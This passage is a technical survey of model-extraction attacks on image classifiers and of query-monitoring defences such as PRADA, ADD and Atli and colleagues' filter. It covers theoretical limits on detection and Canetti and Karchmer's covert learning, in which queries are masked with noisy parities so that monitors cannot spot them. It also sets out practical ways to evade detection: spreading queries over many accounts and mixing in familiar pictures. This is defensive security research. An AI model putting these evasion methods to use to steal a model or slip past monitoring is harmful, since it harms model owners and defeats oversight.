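Knockoff Nets doesn't need to disguise its queries from PRADA, because photographs from one ordinary collection have ordinary distances between them, whatever their subject. *D-ADD* includes DFME among the attacks that PRADA cannot handle, but it tested PRADA with natural photographs. DFME sends pairs of nearly identical queries, which should produce a clear spike near zero in PRADA's list of distances between queries, though most later data-free attacks don't send such pairs.

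### Comparing an account with the training data

In *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (2025), Mei, Zhang and colleagues propose ADD, a detector that compares a run of queries from one account with the victim model's training data. They argue that judging queries one by one must fail, since some honest queries look stranger than some attack queries.

The comparison uses the victim's internal features, the numbers that its last layer turns into class scores. For every class, the owner stores the average of the training pictures' features and their covariance, which describes how they spread. For every account, the owner keeps the features of the latest N queries, with N between 8 and 256. The owner sorts these by predicted class and measures how far each group lies from the stored class, using the squared Fréchet distance. With a single feature,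 this distance is simply

(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

Say the sparrows in the training data have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Two accounts each send four pictures that the victim classifies as sparrows:

| Account | Features of its four queries | Average | Standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.5 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
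| Attacker | 6.5, 7, 7, 7.5 | 7 | 0.35 | 4.42 |

Both accounts sent a picture with a feature of 7, so a detector that looked only at that picture would have to treat them alike. With a threshold of 1, ADD flags only the attacker's.

The account's score is the average of these distances over the classes, weighted by the number of queries in each. Comparing features class by class protects customers who send pictures from only three of the ten classes. When Mei and colleagues compared all the features at once, such customers looked like attackers.

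If the score crosses the threshold, the owner returns a random label. This combination of detector and random labels is called D-ADD, and the longer paper is named after it.

Mei and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 95% of honest queries got through, and then counted the attack queries that got through as well. STL-10 contains nine of CIFAR-10's classes, photographed for a different collection, so it represents customers whose pictures don't quite match the training data:

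| Victim | Customers send | Attacker sends | Confidence | PRADA | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.8% | 49.2% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | 70.2% | 11.1% |
| Flowers | Flowers | Indoor scenes | 51.2% | 17.7% | 0.0% |

The CIFAR-100 result needed a window of 256 queries. The longer paper adds an adjustment that moves each query's features partway towards the centres of the classes the victim considers likely. With this adjustment, a window of 32 was enough to cut the 11.1% to 4.8%. The adjustment is meant to help customers whose pictures differ from the training data, but the evidence is mixed. It helped with handwritten digits from another source (8.0% down to 2.0%), but on STL-10 the share of attack queries let through rose from 1.1% to 5.7%.

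When detection is this accurate, the attacker receives almost nothing but random labels. Mei and colleagues ran three attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier with and without D-ADD. The defence cut the accuracy of Knockoff Nets clones from 87.1% to 10.3%, DFME clones from 91.1% to 10.5%, and clones made with DFMS's hard-label attack from 89.0% to 10.9%, all close to guessing. The victim's own accuracy fell by at most 0.09 points in the first paper and about 0.4 in the second. Both figures come from test images that match the training data, which are the easiest legitimate queries to handle.

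Mei and colleagues also list clone accuracies on CIFAR-10 under Knockoff Nets for Adaptive Misinformation (77.2%) and the ensemble (68.5%). These are the numbers Kariyappa and colleagues reported in 2021, when the undefended clones were somewhat weaker, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is too wide for that to change the ranking.

ADD requires a weaker assumption than Adaptive Misinformation. Individual attack queries can look ordinary, as long as customers' queries are on the whole closer to the training data than attackers' queries and the victim model's features reflect the difference.

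One obvious way around this is to use many accounts. *D-ADD* estimates that an attacker would need thousands, assuming a data-free attack takes 20 million queries. But attackers with a pretrained image generator have made usable clones from 5,000 queries. If each account got a full window of 64 queries past the detector, about 80 accounts would be enough. The detector is also weaker on new accounts, because the owner fills an empty window with features from the training data, which make an attacker's first few queries look more normal.

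The attacker's other way to evade detection is to mix in some realistic pictures. If a window of queries passes when 10% of it looks familiar, the attacker can send nine strange pictures for each familiar one. A shorter window limits this, because a window of eight needs at least one familiar picture and so has room for only seven strange ones.

Mei and colleagues tried such a mixture against a CIFAR-10 model, with about one CIFAR-10 photograph for every ten from CIFAR-100. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in the mixture, the clone reached 89.3% accuracy against an undefended victim and 25.9% against D-ADD. A clone trained on the 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs alone reached 70.8%. They count this as a success for the defence, because adding the CIFAR-100 photographs now makes the clone worse. The attacker's best option is then to send only the CIFAR-10 photographs, which contain nothing unusual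 for the detector to flag.

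## What the out-of-distribution assumption takes for granted

Most designers of defences would not expect an attacker to own 5,000 photographs from the victim's own field, as Mei and colleagues' attacker did. That expectation is one of four premises behind the out-of-distribution assumption:

1. The attacker has no data like the victim's.
2. Pictures that an attacker synthesises stay far from real ones.
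3. Honest customers send only familiar inputs.
4. Someone who had suitable data would not need to copy the model.

An owner who accepts all four assumptions can treat unusual queries as a sign of theft and need not worry about a thief whose queries look normal, because such a thief would have no reason to steal the model.

Kariyappa and Qureshi designed Adaptive Misinformation only for an attacker they call "data-limited". The usual justification for the out-of-distribution assumption is that a prediction interface returns only answers and so hides the training data. *MISLEADER* (2025) reports this justification but rejects the assumption. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the 47 attack papers they compared define what the attacker knows and can do.

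*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which protects graph neural networks, still assumes the owner knows that attack queries will probably be out-of-distribution. *ADS-C* (2026) calls detecting out-of-distribution queries futile against an attacker who has in-distribution data.

### A filter that catches unrelated photographs

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, both defended the assumption and attacked it. They first repeated the Knockoff Nets attack on five classifiers, sending each one 100,000 ImageNet photographs, and then built a filter to stop it:

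1. The owner takes a 101-layer network that already recognises ImageNet's categories and freezes its weights.
2. The owner replaces the last layer with a logistic regression, the type of model in the flower example, so that only one small layer needs training.
3. That layer learns to separate the victim's training pictures from 90,000 random ImageNet photographs. If a class appears in both collections, the owner first drops it from the victim's pictures.
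4. The filter sits in front of the victim and judges each query alone, so spreading queries over many accounts does not help the attacker.

For the test, the victim's unused pictures represented customers' queries, and another 10,000 ImageNet photographs represented the attacker's. The last column shows how many attack pictures the owner would catch by looking only at the victim's top probability, with a threshold that lets 95% of customers' pictures through:

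| Victim's task | Victim accuracy | Clone accuracy, no filter | Attack pictures caught | Customers' pictures passed | Caught by confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech-256) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 63% | 56% | 13% |
| 200 bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 93% | 93% | 39% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 71.1% | 53.5% | 99% | 99% | 5% |
| 43 traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% | 99% | 99% | 77% |
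| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 94.6% | 88.2% | 96% | 96% | 33% |

On four of the five tasks, the filter works very well and far better than confidence. The most striking result is for eye disease, where confidence flags 5% of both the retina and the ImageNet photographs, no better than flagging at random.

The exception is Caltech-256, where the filter catches 63% of the attacker's pictures but also rejects 44% of the customers' pictures, which is close to guessing. Many of Caltech-256's classes are also in ImageNet, so an attacker who sends ImageNet photographs sends much the same things as a customer. Atli and colleagues conclude that the filter suits victim models with a specific task, such as reading traffic signs, but not general-purpose classifiers.

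Atli and colleagues trained the filter with ImageNet pictures as the examples of attack queries, so it might have recognised only ImageNet. To check, they tested it on 20,000 photographs from another public collection, OpenImages, and no figure changed by more than three points. However, both collections consist of ordinary photographs, and the researchers did not test the filter on synthesised pictures.

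Atli and colleagues then argue that a better-informed attacker would defeat the filter. Someone who knows what the victim model is for can collect pictures on that subject, and the more these resemble the victim's training data, the harder they are to detect. They did not test this. They say that in the worst case the share of customers' pictures that pass would drop to 50%, which would be true of a filter retrained to separate two indistinguishable sets. The bird filter they built would still pass 93% of bird photographs, whoever sent them, so it would catch about 7% of the attacker's.

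An owner could still charge customers in advance for 100,000 queries or more. This would make it expensive to open many accounts, but it would also shut out small customers. Atli and colleagues conclude that an owner can't offer cheap, plentiful queries and also protect a model from copying. In a later talk, *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, team member Asokan rates detecting a realistic attacker as "difficult/impossible". He instead recommends deterring attackers with techniques that help an owner prove that a suspect model is a copy.

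### How hard it is to find similar pictures

Atli and colleagues point to public research datasets, search engines and data vendors as sources of unlabelled pictures from almost any field. Researchers have seldom studied attackers who collect pictures this way. Of the 44 papers on copying image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed in *Attackers Can Do Better*, 18% gave the attacker data from the victim's field but from a different source. Unrelated pictures appeared in 49%, the victim's own kind of data in 33% and synthetic pictures in 27%, with some papers using more than one type. Oliynyk and colleagues consider data from the victim's field easy to gather and potentially the most threatening.

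They tested it with CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, against the 34-layer victim. With 10,000 hard labels the clone reached 84.8%, compared with 73.7% for synthetic pictures and 92.0% for the victim's own training pictures. With 45,000 it reached 89.4%, the same as CaBaGE reached with 8 million hard labels, although CaBaGE's clone did not start from pretrained weights. At $1 to $2 per thousand queries, the 45,000 queries would cost $45 to $90.

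Private training data need not be distinctive, so it may be less safe than its owners think. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) tests dataset inference, a method meant to detect whether a suspect model is a copy. The researchers split CIFAR-10 into random halves and trained one model on each. Dataset inference flagged the second model as stolen with high confidence, although the two models shared no training images. The researchers add that two companies may have bought their data from the same vendor. A rival that did so would send queries that resemble the victim's own training set.

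An attacker has reason to look for such pictures, because unsuitable ones produce less accurate clones. When Atli and colleagues' bird classifier returned only hard labels, ImageNet queries gave a clone with 18.0% accuracy, compared with 54.8% with soft labels. When they used retina photographs to copy the other four classifiers, the clones' accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 41.9%.

### Strange pictures that get confident answers

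The assumption that synthesised pictures stay far from real ones is weaker now that attacks such as DiMEx and Stealix start from pretrained image generators, which have learned what photographs look like. It still holds for generators that start from random weights, like DFME's, but a detector that relies on confidence can still fail to flag their pictures as unusual.

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) sent images of random noise to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which gave 59% of them a top probability above 90%. A filter that accepted any query above that threshold as normal would let through more than half of these images.

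They could fix this by raising the softmax temperature to 2, which takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The share of static above 90% then fell to 0.00001%. But the adjustment also lowers the classifier's confidence on real photographs. If the classifier is 95% sure of "frog" and splits the rest evenly among the other nine classes, the adjustment reduces its confidence to 59%. It would have to start at about 99.9% to stay above the threshold. The share of CIFAR-10 test pictures below the threshold rose from 4.7% to 15.9%.

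### Customers who send unfamiliar pictures

Those test pictures came from the same collection as the training set, so they are as familiar as a customer's queries can be. Real customers' pictures can differ more from the training set. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the system had learned from high-resolution images, while the nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures, and those patients had to come back another day.

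Those clinics were the system's intended customers and weren't copying a model, but their pictures still differed from its training data. Atli and colleagues' filter would probably accept a dim retina photograph, because the photograph only has to look more like a retina than like a dog. But detectors that measure how well a picture matches the training data, such as SAME or the confidence threshold, make no such allowance.

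Some services receive unfamiliar queries from legitimate customers. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) protects encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers which customers then use to train models of their own. An owner who trained an encoder on ImageNet should expect some customers to send photos of house numbers. B4B therefore measures how much of the encoder's output space a user's queries cover, not how familiar the queries are. A customer with one task gets outputs from a small part of that space, while someone copying the encoder has to cover much more of it.

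Watching groups of accounts for similar queries also causes false alarms. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) points out that students with the same homework deadline send similar queries too.

### The argument that a thief with data gains only labels

If a defence cannot detect an attacker who has pictures from the victim's field, the owner has to rely on such an attacker having no reason to steal the model. Kariyappa and Qureshi say that an attacker with a labelled dataset could train a model on it instead. *D-ADD* goes further and calls extraction unnecessary for anyone with adequate samples from the training distribution, without saying that the samples need labels. Pictures are often easy to get but labels are not, so an attacker with only pictures could still have a reason to copy the model.

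Shafran and colleagues make the most careful case for this view. They agree with Atli and colleagues that a defence can stop an attacker whose queries are all in-distribution only by degrading the answers customers pay for. But they disagree with Atli and colleagues about how much harm such attacks do, and think researchers often exaggerate the threat.

Shafran and colleagues first consider an attacker who has a random part of the victim's own training set. The clone reached 79.2% accuracy with 10% of CIFAR-10's training images and 92.1% with half of them, compared with the victim's 95.5%. They then let the attacker fill the rest of a 50,000-query budget with random images, house numbers or CIFAR-100 photographs. The extra images helped a lot when the attacker had only 1% of the training set, but an attacker with half of it gained at most 1.4%.

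They also asked why unrelated pictures help at all. If a classifier divides a plane with the line y = αx, and customers only ask about points with x between 20 and 80, an attacker can find α from any two points on the line, even points far outside that range. In the same way, flowers with no petals were enough to recover the flower model's weights. If the owner changes the line's slope beyond each end of the range, an attacker who doesn't know the range has five numbers to find and needs at least six points. If the owner adds another change of slope on each side, the attacker has nine numbers to find and needs at least ten points.

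Shafran and colleagues built a version of this into real classifiers. When the victim's top probability is below a threshold, the system finds which reference point, out of five per class, is nearest to the picture's features, and answers with typical probabilities for some other class. Very similar pictures mostly get the same false class, so the answers look like those of an ordinary classifier. This removed most of the benefit of sending extra pictures, and sometimes left attackers with less accurate copies than if they had sent only their few real pictures.

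So an owner can make out-of-distribution queries nearly useless, but this also makes the model less accurate for customers. With the temperature at 2 and a 90% threshold, the victim's accuracy drops from 95.5% to 84.1%, and with a 95% threshold to 60.4%. Shafran and colleagues present the system as a measuring tool, not a defence, which is fair. It also worked less well on a language task in which the model judges how two sentences relate. The victim confidently answered strings of real words in random order because they share so much vocabulary with real sentences.

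Finally, they trained clones on the same pictures with three kinds of label: the victim's soft labels, its hard labels and the true labels from the dataset. Accuracy was nearly the same with all three, and with 30% of the training set the clones learned equally fast. They write that the victim "merely serves as a labeling oracle". But this test may underestimate the value of soft labels, because the pictures came from the victim's own training set. A network tends to give nearly all the probability to one class on pictures it was trained on, so the victim's soft labels probably added little to its hard labels.

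### When the labels are worth taking

Even if a thief gains only labels, the labels may be worth having. Shafran and colleagues put the cost of paying people to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at $2,000 on Google's labelling service or $2,400 on Amazon's, about three to four cents each. DFME's 20 million queries would cost less than $2,400 only if each cost under $0.00012. Orekondy and colleagues' rate of $1 to $2 per thousand queries is 8 to 17 times higher, so at that rate DFME would cost more than paying people for the labels.

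An attacker who already has the pictures, however, could use the victim model to label all 60,000 for $60 to $120 at the same rate. This is far cheaper than paying people to label them, although it saves only around $2,000.

The saving from stealing labels can be even smaller. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures without labels and used MixMatch, which also trains on unlabelled pictures by guessing their labels. With 250 queries the clone reached 88.0% accuracy, against 95.75% for the victim. Paying people to label 250 pictures would cost about $10. So for everyday photographs, it is roughly true that someone with data has no need to steal.

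An attacker who already has labelled data can still gain by querying the victim, if the victim has learned more than the labels contain. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier that had also been trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They trained some clones on ImageNet photographs with the dataset's own labels and others on ImageNet photographs with the victim's probabilities. Although ImageNet's labels are free and good, the clones trained on the victim's probabilities had higher top-five accuracy in every comparison, by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

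That is a modest gain, but it comes from comparing the victim's answers with labels that already existed. In many fields there are no labels to download. Atli and colleagues' eye-disease classifier learned from 85,108 graded retina photographs, and a random person hired online for four cents can't grade a retina. Shafran and colleagues accept this exception and name medical data as a case where the victim may be the cheapest source of labels.

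Someone who copies a model to prepare an attack on it needs a clone that makes the same mistakes, and training the clone on correct labels from elsewhere would remove those mistakes. A spammer with a million labelled emails would therefore still have a reason to query a particular company's spam filter.

### Which victims fit the assumption

The assumption that an attacker's queries will look unusual is weak for classifiers of everyday objects. Anyone can download pictures of trucks or generate them. A classifier trained on Caltech-256 covers so many of the same subjects as ordinary photo collections that Atli and colleagues' filter missed over a third of the Knockoff Nets queries and rejected 44% of customers' images. However, an attacker who already has suitable images gains little by copying the model, unless it was trained on far more data than the attacker could collect. The assumption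 is weaker still for encoders and other general-purpose services, because their legitimate customers routinely send unfamiliar inputs.

A detector's high score can overstate the protection it gives, as the traffic-sign model shows. Atli and colleagues' filter caught 99% of the ImageNet photographs, but anyone with a camera can take pictures of road signs that it would pass. Labelling those pictures takes no expertise either, so a thief would save little work by getting the labels from the model.

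The assumption that an attacker's queries look unusual fits best where the pictures are private and specialised, such as medical scans or photographs of faulty turbine blades. An outsider has no such pictures and may struggle to synthesise them, as Stealix's generator did with retinas. If customers' pictures are also reasonably uniform, a filter like Atli and colleagues' should stop an outsider who sends arbitrary pictures from the web.

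But a clinic or a rival company might also want to copy such a model. It may have thousands of ungraded retina photographs and no specialist to grade them, so the victim model's answers would be most useful to it. Its queries would be retina photographs, and the filter passes 99% of those.

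## What no detector can do from queries alone

A better filter than Atli and colleagues' could catch some of a rival clinic's retina photographs only if they differ in some way from what customers send. The size of that difference limits how well any detector can work, however much computing power the owner has.

### The limit for a single query

Suppose the owner of an eye-disease classifier sorts incoming pictures into three kinds and knows how often customers and attackers send each:

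| Picture | Customers | Attackers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp retina photograph | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| Dim retina photograph | 28% | 30% | +2 points |
| Anything else | 2% | 10% | +8 points |

The owner's best policy is to flag the kinds of pictures that attackers send more often than customers do, which here are the dim photographs and "anything else". That catches 40% of the attackers' pictures and flags 30% of the customers', a gap of 10 points. No other choice gives a larger gap.

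This largest gap is called the total variation distance. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) writes it as the maximum of P(A) − Q(A) over all sets of inputs A. Here P(A) is the chance that an attacker's query falls in A, and Q(A) is the chance that a customer's does. The distance is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The limit on detectors takes only a few lines to prove. A detector that answers yes or no flags some set of inputs A. Its true-positive rate (the share of attack queries it flags) is P(A), and its false-positive rate (the share of customers' queries it flags) is Q(A). The difference is P(A) − Q(A), which can't be larger than the maximum, so

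true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ d,

where d is the total variation distance. A detector that flags at random, with probability φ(x) for input x, does no better. Its difference is Σ φ(x)(P(x) − Q(x)), and this is largest when φ(x) is 1 wherever P(x) exceeds Q(x) and 0 everywhere else. That is a yes-or-no detector again.

If the total variation distance between the distributions of customers' queries and attack queries is 0.10, a detector that flags 5% of customers' queries can catch at most 15% of attack queries. If the distance is 0, any detector flags both kinds of query at the same rate.

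The inequality also lets us use a detector's results to put a lower bound on the distance between two sources. Atli and colleagues' bird filter caught 93% of ImageNet photographs and wrongly flagged 7% of customers' pictures. That gap of 86 points means the distance between those two sources is at least 0.86. But a small gap is not evidence that two sources are alike, because the detector may just be bad. On the eye-disease task, confidence had a gap of zero, while the filter had a gap of 98 points on the same pictures.

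Processing the queries first can't raise the limit, because no computation on a picture can increase the differences between the sources. Real detectors usually fall short of the limit because reaching it requires knowing how often attackers send each input, which the owner doesn't know.

### What more queries add

If an account's queries are independent of each other, a detector that sees n of them faces a looser limit:

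true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

This comes from a rule that Kontorovich quotes for two independent queries. If their distances are d₁ and d₂, the distance for the pair is at most d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂, which equals 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂). Adding one query at a time gives the formula. These are the limits for several distances:

| Distance per query | 1 query | 50 queries | 500 queries | 5,000 queries |
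|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the distance is 0.01 per query, the distance D over 50 queries is at most about 0.39, so a detector that flags 5% of honest accounts can catch at most 44% of attackers' accounts. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, relate D to the chance of identifying an attacker. If an account is equally likely to belong to a customer or an attacker, the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + D)/2. That is at most about 70% in this example, and 50% when D is 0, however long the owner watches.

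Detectors often can't reach even this limit. Suppose that 1% of an attacker's pictures carry a mark that no customer's picture has. An owner who waits for the mark will see it within 50 queries with probability 0.39 and have no false alarms, which is exactly the limit. Suppose instead that 50.5% of the attacker's pictures are dark, against 49.5% of the customers'. The distance per query is again 0.01, but after 50 queries the largest possible gap between the detection and false-alarm rates is only about 0.06. To reach a gap of 0.5, the owner needs about 69 queries for the mark and about 4,500 for the dark pictures. Avital and colleagues show that these cases are roughly the extremes, because while the total distance is small, it grows at least with the square root of the number of queries and at most in proportion to it.

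Small query budgets therefore help an attacker hide as well as save money. Oliynyk and colleagues trained a clone on 45,000 pictures from CINIC-10. At 50 queries per account, that would take 900 accounts. An owner who pooled the queries from those accounts would have far more evidence, but would first have to identify the accounts among all the others.

The formula fails if the queries depend on one another, as DFME's nearly identical pairs do. The general limit is the distance between whole sequences of queries, which can be close to 1 even when each query looks normal on its own.

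### What it costs to look ordinary

An attacker can shrink the distance by sending more of what customers send. The cost depends on whether ordinary queries teach the clone anything.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* considers an attacker who wants a chatbot's answers to mathematical questions. In its logs of real conversations, 1.48% of the queries were of this kind. The attacker is hardest to detect when sending real users' queries with a slightly higher share of mathematical ones. If ordinary users sent 19,680 queries over twelve weeks, about 291 would be mathematical. An attacker sending the same total could include only about 51 extra mathematical queries and stay hidden from an ideal monitor that knew which accounts to watch and allowed 1% false alarms. The number of extra queries that can stay hidden grows with the square root of the total, so an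 attacker who sent four times as many queries could include only twice as many extra mathematical ones.

The same paper shows that a small difference delays detection but doesn't prevent it. On average, the best monitor takes about ln(1/α)/D weeks to detect an attack, where α is the false-alarm rate and D is the KL divergence between the monitor's weekly scores with and without an attack. With α at 1%, detection takes about 9 weeks if D is 0.5 and about 92 weeks if D is 0.05. An attacker who needs only a month of queries could finish before detection in either case.

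Someone copying an image classifier may be able to use ordinary-looking queries without making the clone worse, because images like the classifier's training data also produce the best clones. On language models, too, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) found that detectors caught an attack built on templates but largely missed one that drew its queries from a fixed pool.

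### When almost everyone is honest

A detector with a large gap between its two rates can still be wrong most of the time, because attackers are rare. Suppose that 1% of a million queries are attacks, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From attackers | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| From customers | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 59,000 |

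Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged queries, about 16%, are attack queries. Refusing every flagged query would therefore block about five legitimate queries for each attack query.

People tend to expect a figure near 95%, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examines this mistake in systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, and concludes that the false-alarm rate limits their performance. The same holds here. If the detector caught every attack query, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 95% but wrongly flagged 1% of customers' queries instead of 5%, 49% of its alarms would be correct, and if it wrongly flagged 0.1%, 91% would be.

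Judging whole accounts doesn't remove the problem. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* gives 50 attacking accounts among 100,000 as plausible for a large provider. A detector with the same 95% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate would flag about 48 of those 50 and about 5,000 honest accounts, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts would be attackers.

Some honest customers also behave exactly like a thief, such as a company that tests a model systematically before buying. The paper proves a limit on detection in this case. Suppose a group of such customers turns up in a fraction π of ordinary weeks, and the owner accepts false alarms in a fraction α of ordinary weeks. Then no detector can catch the attack in more than α/π of the weeks when it happens. If π is 10% and α is 1%, the detector catches at most 10% of attacks. A week with the attack looks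 just like a week with the honest group, so a detector that fired in half of the attack weeks would also fire in half of the honest group's weeks, and those alone would bring false alarms to 5% of ordinary weeks.

### Learning in front of an audience

These limits apply even to detectors with unlimited time. A real detector's time is limited, which gives an attacker another way to hide. Encryption works on the same principle. Someone who tried every key could tell an encrypted message from random characters, but that would take far too long.

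In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) asked whether someone could learn a function by querying it while an observer who sees every query and answer learns nothing useful. Their motivating example is Alice, a biologist whose experiments are public. She wants to find out which features of a molecule make it bind to a protein, while keeping her findings and initial guesses secret.

Their definition has two conditions. First, the learner must end up with a model close to the best one in the class it is considering. Second, an efficient program given only some random examples of the function (random inputs with their answers) must be able to produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real one. The observer therefore cannot work out anything from the real record that it could not have worked out from random examples.

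Covert Learning is useful for functions that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn with chosen queries. If random examples were enough, the observer could learn the function too. Computer scientists believe that decision trees are such functions, and *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) connects the difficulty of learning them from random examples to learning with errors (LWE), a well-studied problem about solving noisy equations.

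### Learning Parity with Noise

Canetti and Karchmer base the hiding on a similar problem, Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), where the task is to find a secret string of bits from many samples. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A secret such as 1010 picks out the first and third positions. In the random string 1100, the bits in those positions are 1 and 0, so their parity is 1. Each LPN sample consists of a random string and the parity of the bits that the secret picks out, flipped with some fixed probability below one half.

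Each sample is a linear equation in the secret's bits. Without the flips, the bits would be easy to solve for given enough equations, just as three queries were enough for the flower model. But solving the equations means adding them together, and the errors build up. If each equation is wrong 10% of the time, the sum of two is wrong 18% of the time, the sum of ten 45%, and the sum of twenty 49%, which is almost random.

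*Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual LPN assumption that, once the strings are long enough, no polynomial-time algorithm can recover the secret with any constant probability of success. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the string length n. The stronger, subexponential form assumes that algorithms that run for 2 to the power nᶜ steps also fail, for some constant c between 0 and 1.

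No one has proved either form, but cryptographers rely on problems of this kind. According to *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise* (Shiu, 2026), the encryption schemes HQC and Classic McEliece depend on LPN being hard, and the best known attacks on ordinary computers take exponential time at relevant sizes.

### How to mask a query

Suppose the victim's answer is the parity of the first and third bits of a four-bit input. The attacker knows that it is some parity but not which bits it uses. Sending 1000 would reveal whether the first bit counts, but such a query is conspicuous. Canetti and Karchmer's method hides it like this:

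1. The attacker sends as many random inputs as there are bits, here 0110, 1101, 1011 and 0011. The answers are 1, 1, 0 and 1.
2. The attacker secretly chooses some of these inputs, say 0110 and 1011, and adds them bit by bit, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The sum is 1101.
3. The attacker flips a few bits of the sum at random. Flipping the second bit gives 1001, which is the mask.
4. The attacker adds the mask to 1000, sends the result, 0001, and gets the answer 0.
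5. The attacker adds up the answers to the two chosen inputs, 1 + 0 = 1, and adds this to the 0 just received. The result is 1, so the first bit counts.

The last step works because the parity of a sum is the sum of the parities, so the attacker can use the answers it already has for the chosen inputs to cancel the mask's effect. Flipping the second bit did no harm because the victim ignores it. If step 3 had flipped the first or third bit, the decoded answer would have been wrong, but the attacker can repeat the question under new masks.

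The owner sees 0110, 1101, 1011, 0011 and 0001. To tell that the last one is a masked query, the owner would have to work out which inputs the attacker combined. Every bit of the mask is a learning parity with noise (LPN) sample whose secret is the attacker's choice of inputs, so a program that could distinguish masked queries from random strings could also break LPN.

With four bits the owner could try every combination, but long inputs rule this out. If inputs have 10,000 bits, and the secret choice and the flips each involve about 1% of the positions, there are roughly 2^1,600 likely masks among 2^10,000 possible strings. The masked queries therefore occupy a tiny part of the input space, and their total variation distance from random strings is close to 1. A detector with unlimited time would almost never miss them, but if LPN is hard, an efficient detector does no better than guessing.

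A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and returns the answer at the end of the path. The attacker can't decode queries to a tree one at a time, because the answer for a sum of inputs is not the sum of the answers. Instead, Canetti and Karchmer pool all the answers to find the parities that agree with the tree noticeably more than half the time, then combine these parities into a weighted vote that approximates the tree.

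The flips in the masks limit this to parities of only a few bits. If each bit flips with probability 0.1, the parity of three bits is unchanged in 76% of the masked queries, but the parity of twenty bits is unchanged in only 51%. The proof also uses a version of LPN in which the secret contains few 1s. That version is hard if ordinary LPN is subexponentially hard, which is why the proof uses the stronger assumption.

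### Hiding without any assumption

An attacker who already holds some random examples that the owner can't see doesn't always need LPN. For example, an attacker of the same victim might privately know that the answer for 0110 is 1. The attacker flips the first bit, sends 1110 and gets the answer 0, so the first bit affects the answer. Since 0110 was a random string, 1110 is also a random string, and the owner sees only that query.

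Canetti and Karchmer prove that this method hides the learner perfectly, even from an observer with unlimited computing power, because the total variation distance between the attacker's queries and random ones is 0. The method works for functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, a number that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

An attacker with two accounts might not need private examples. One account could send 0110 and the other 1110. An owner who checks each account separately sees only random strings, and would have to compare the accounts to notice that the strings differ by a single bit.

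Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Quantum Learning*, also avoid computational assumptions, but for learners who work with quantum data.

### Karchmer's theorem

Canetti and Karchmer had already warned that their learners could get past defences that monitor queries. In 2023 Karchmer turned the warning into a theorem about a whole class of defences, which he called observational. These try to detect model extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries, as PRADA and ADD do. He asked two things of such a defence:

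- Completeness means that honest clients can use the model freely.
- Soundness means that the defence catches malicious clients and stops them from reverse-engineering the model.

Either is easy to achieve alone. A defence that never blocks anyone is complete, and one that blocks everyone is sound.

Karchmer proved that, if the subexponential LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence with a basic form of completeness can be sound for models that polynomial-size decision trees can compute.

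A defence must let through honest customers who send random inputs. Suppose it let 99% of them through but blocked 60% of covert learners, who send masked queries. Anyone could then distinguish masked queries from random ones by submitting both to the defence and recording its decisions, which would break learning parity with noise (LPN). So if LPN is hard, the defence must let covert learners through almost as often as it does these customers.

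The attacker can choose all the queries in advance without knowing how the defence works. Unlike the total variation limit, the theorem therefore applies even when the queries' purpose could in principle be recognised, and an owner cannot escape it by designing a better detector within the class.

### Where the theorem stops

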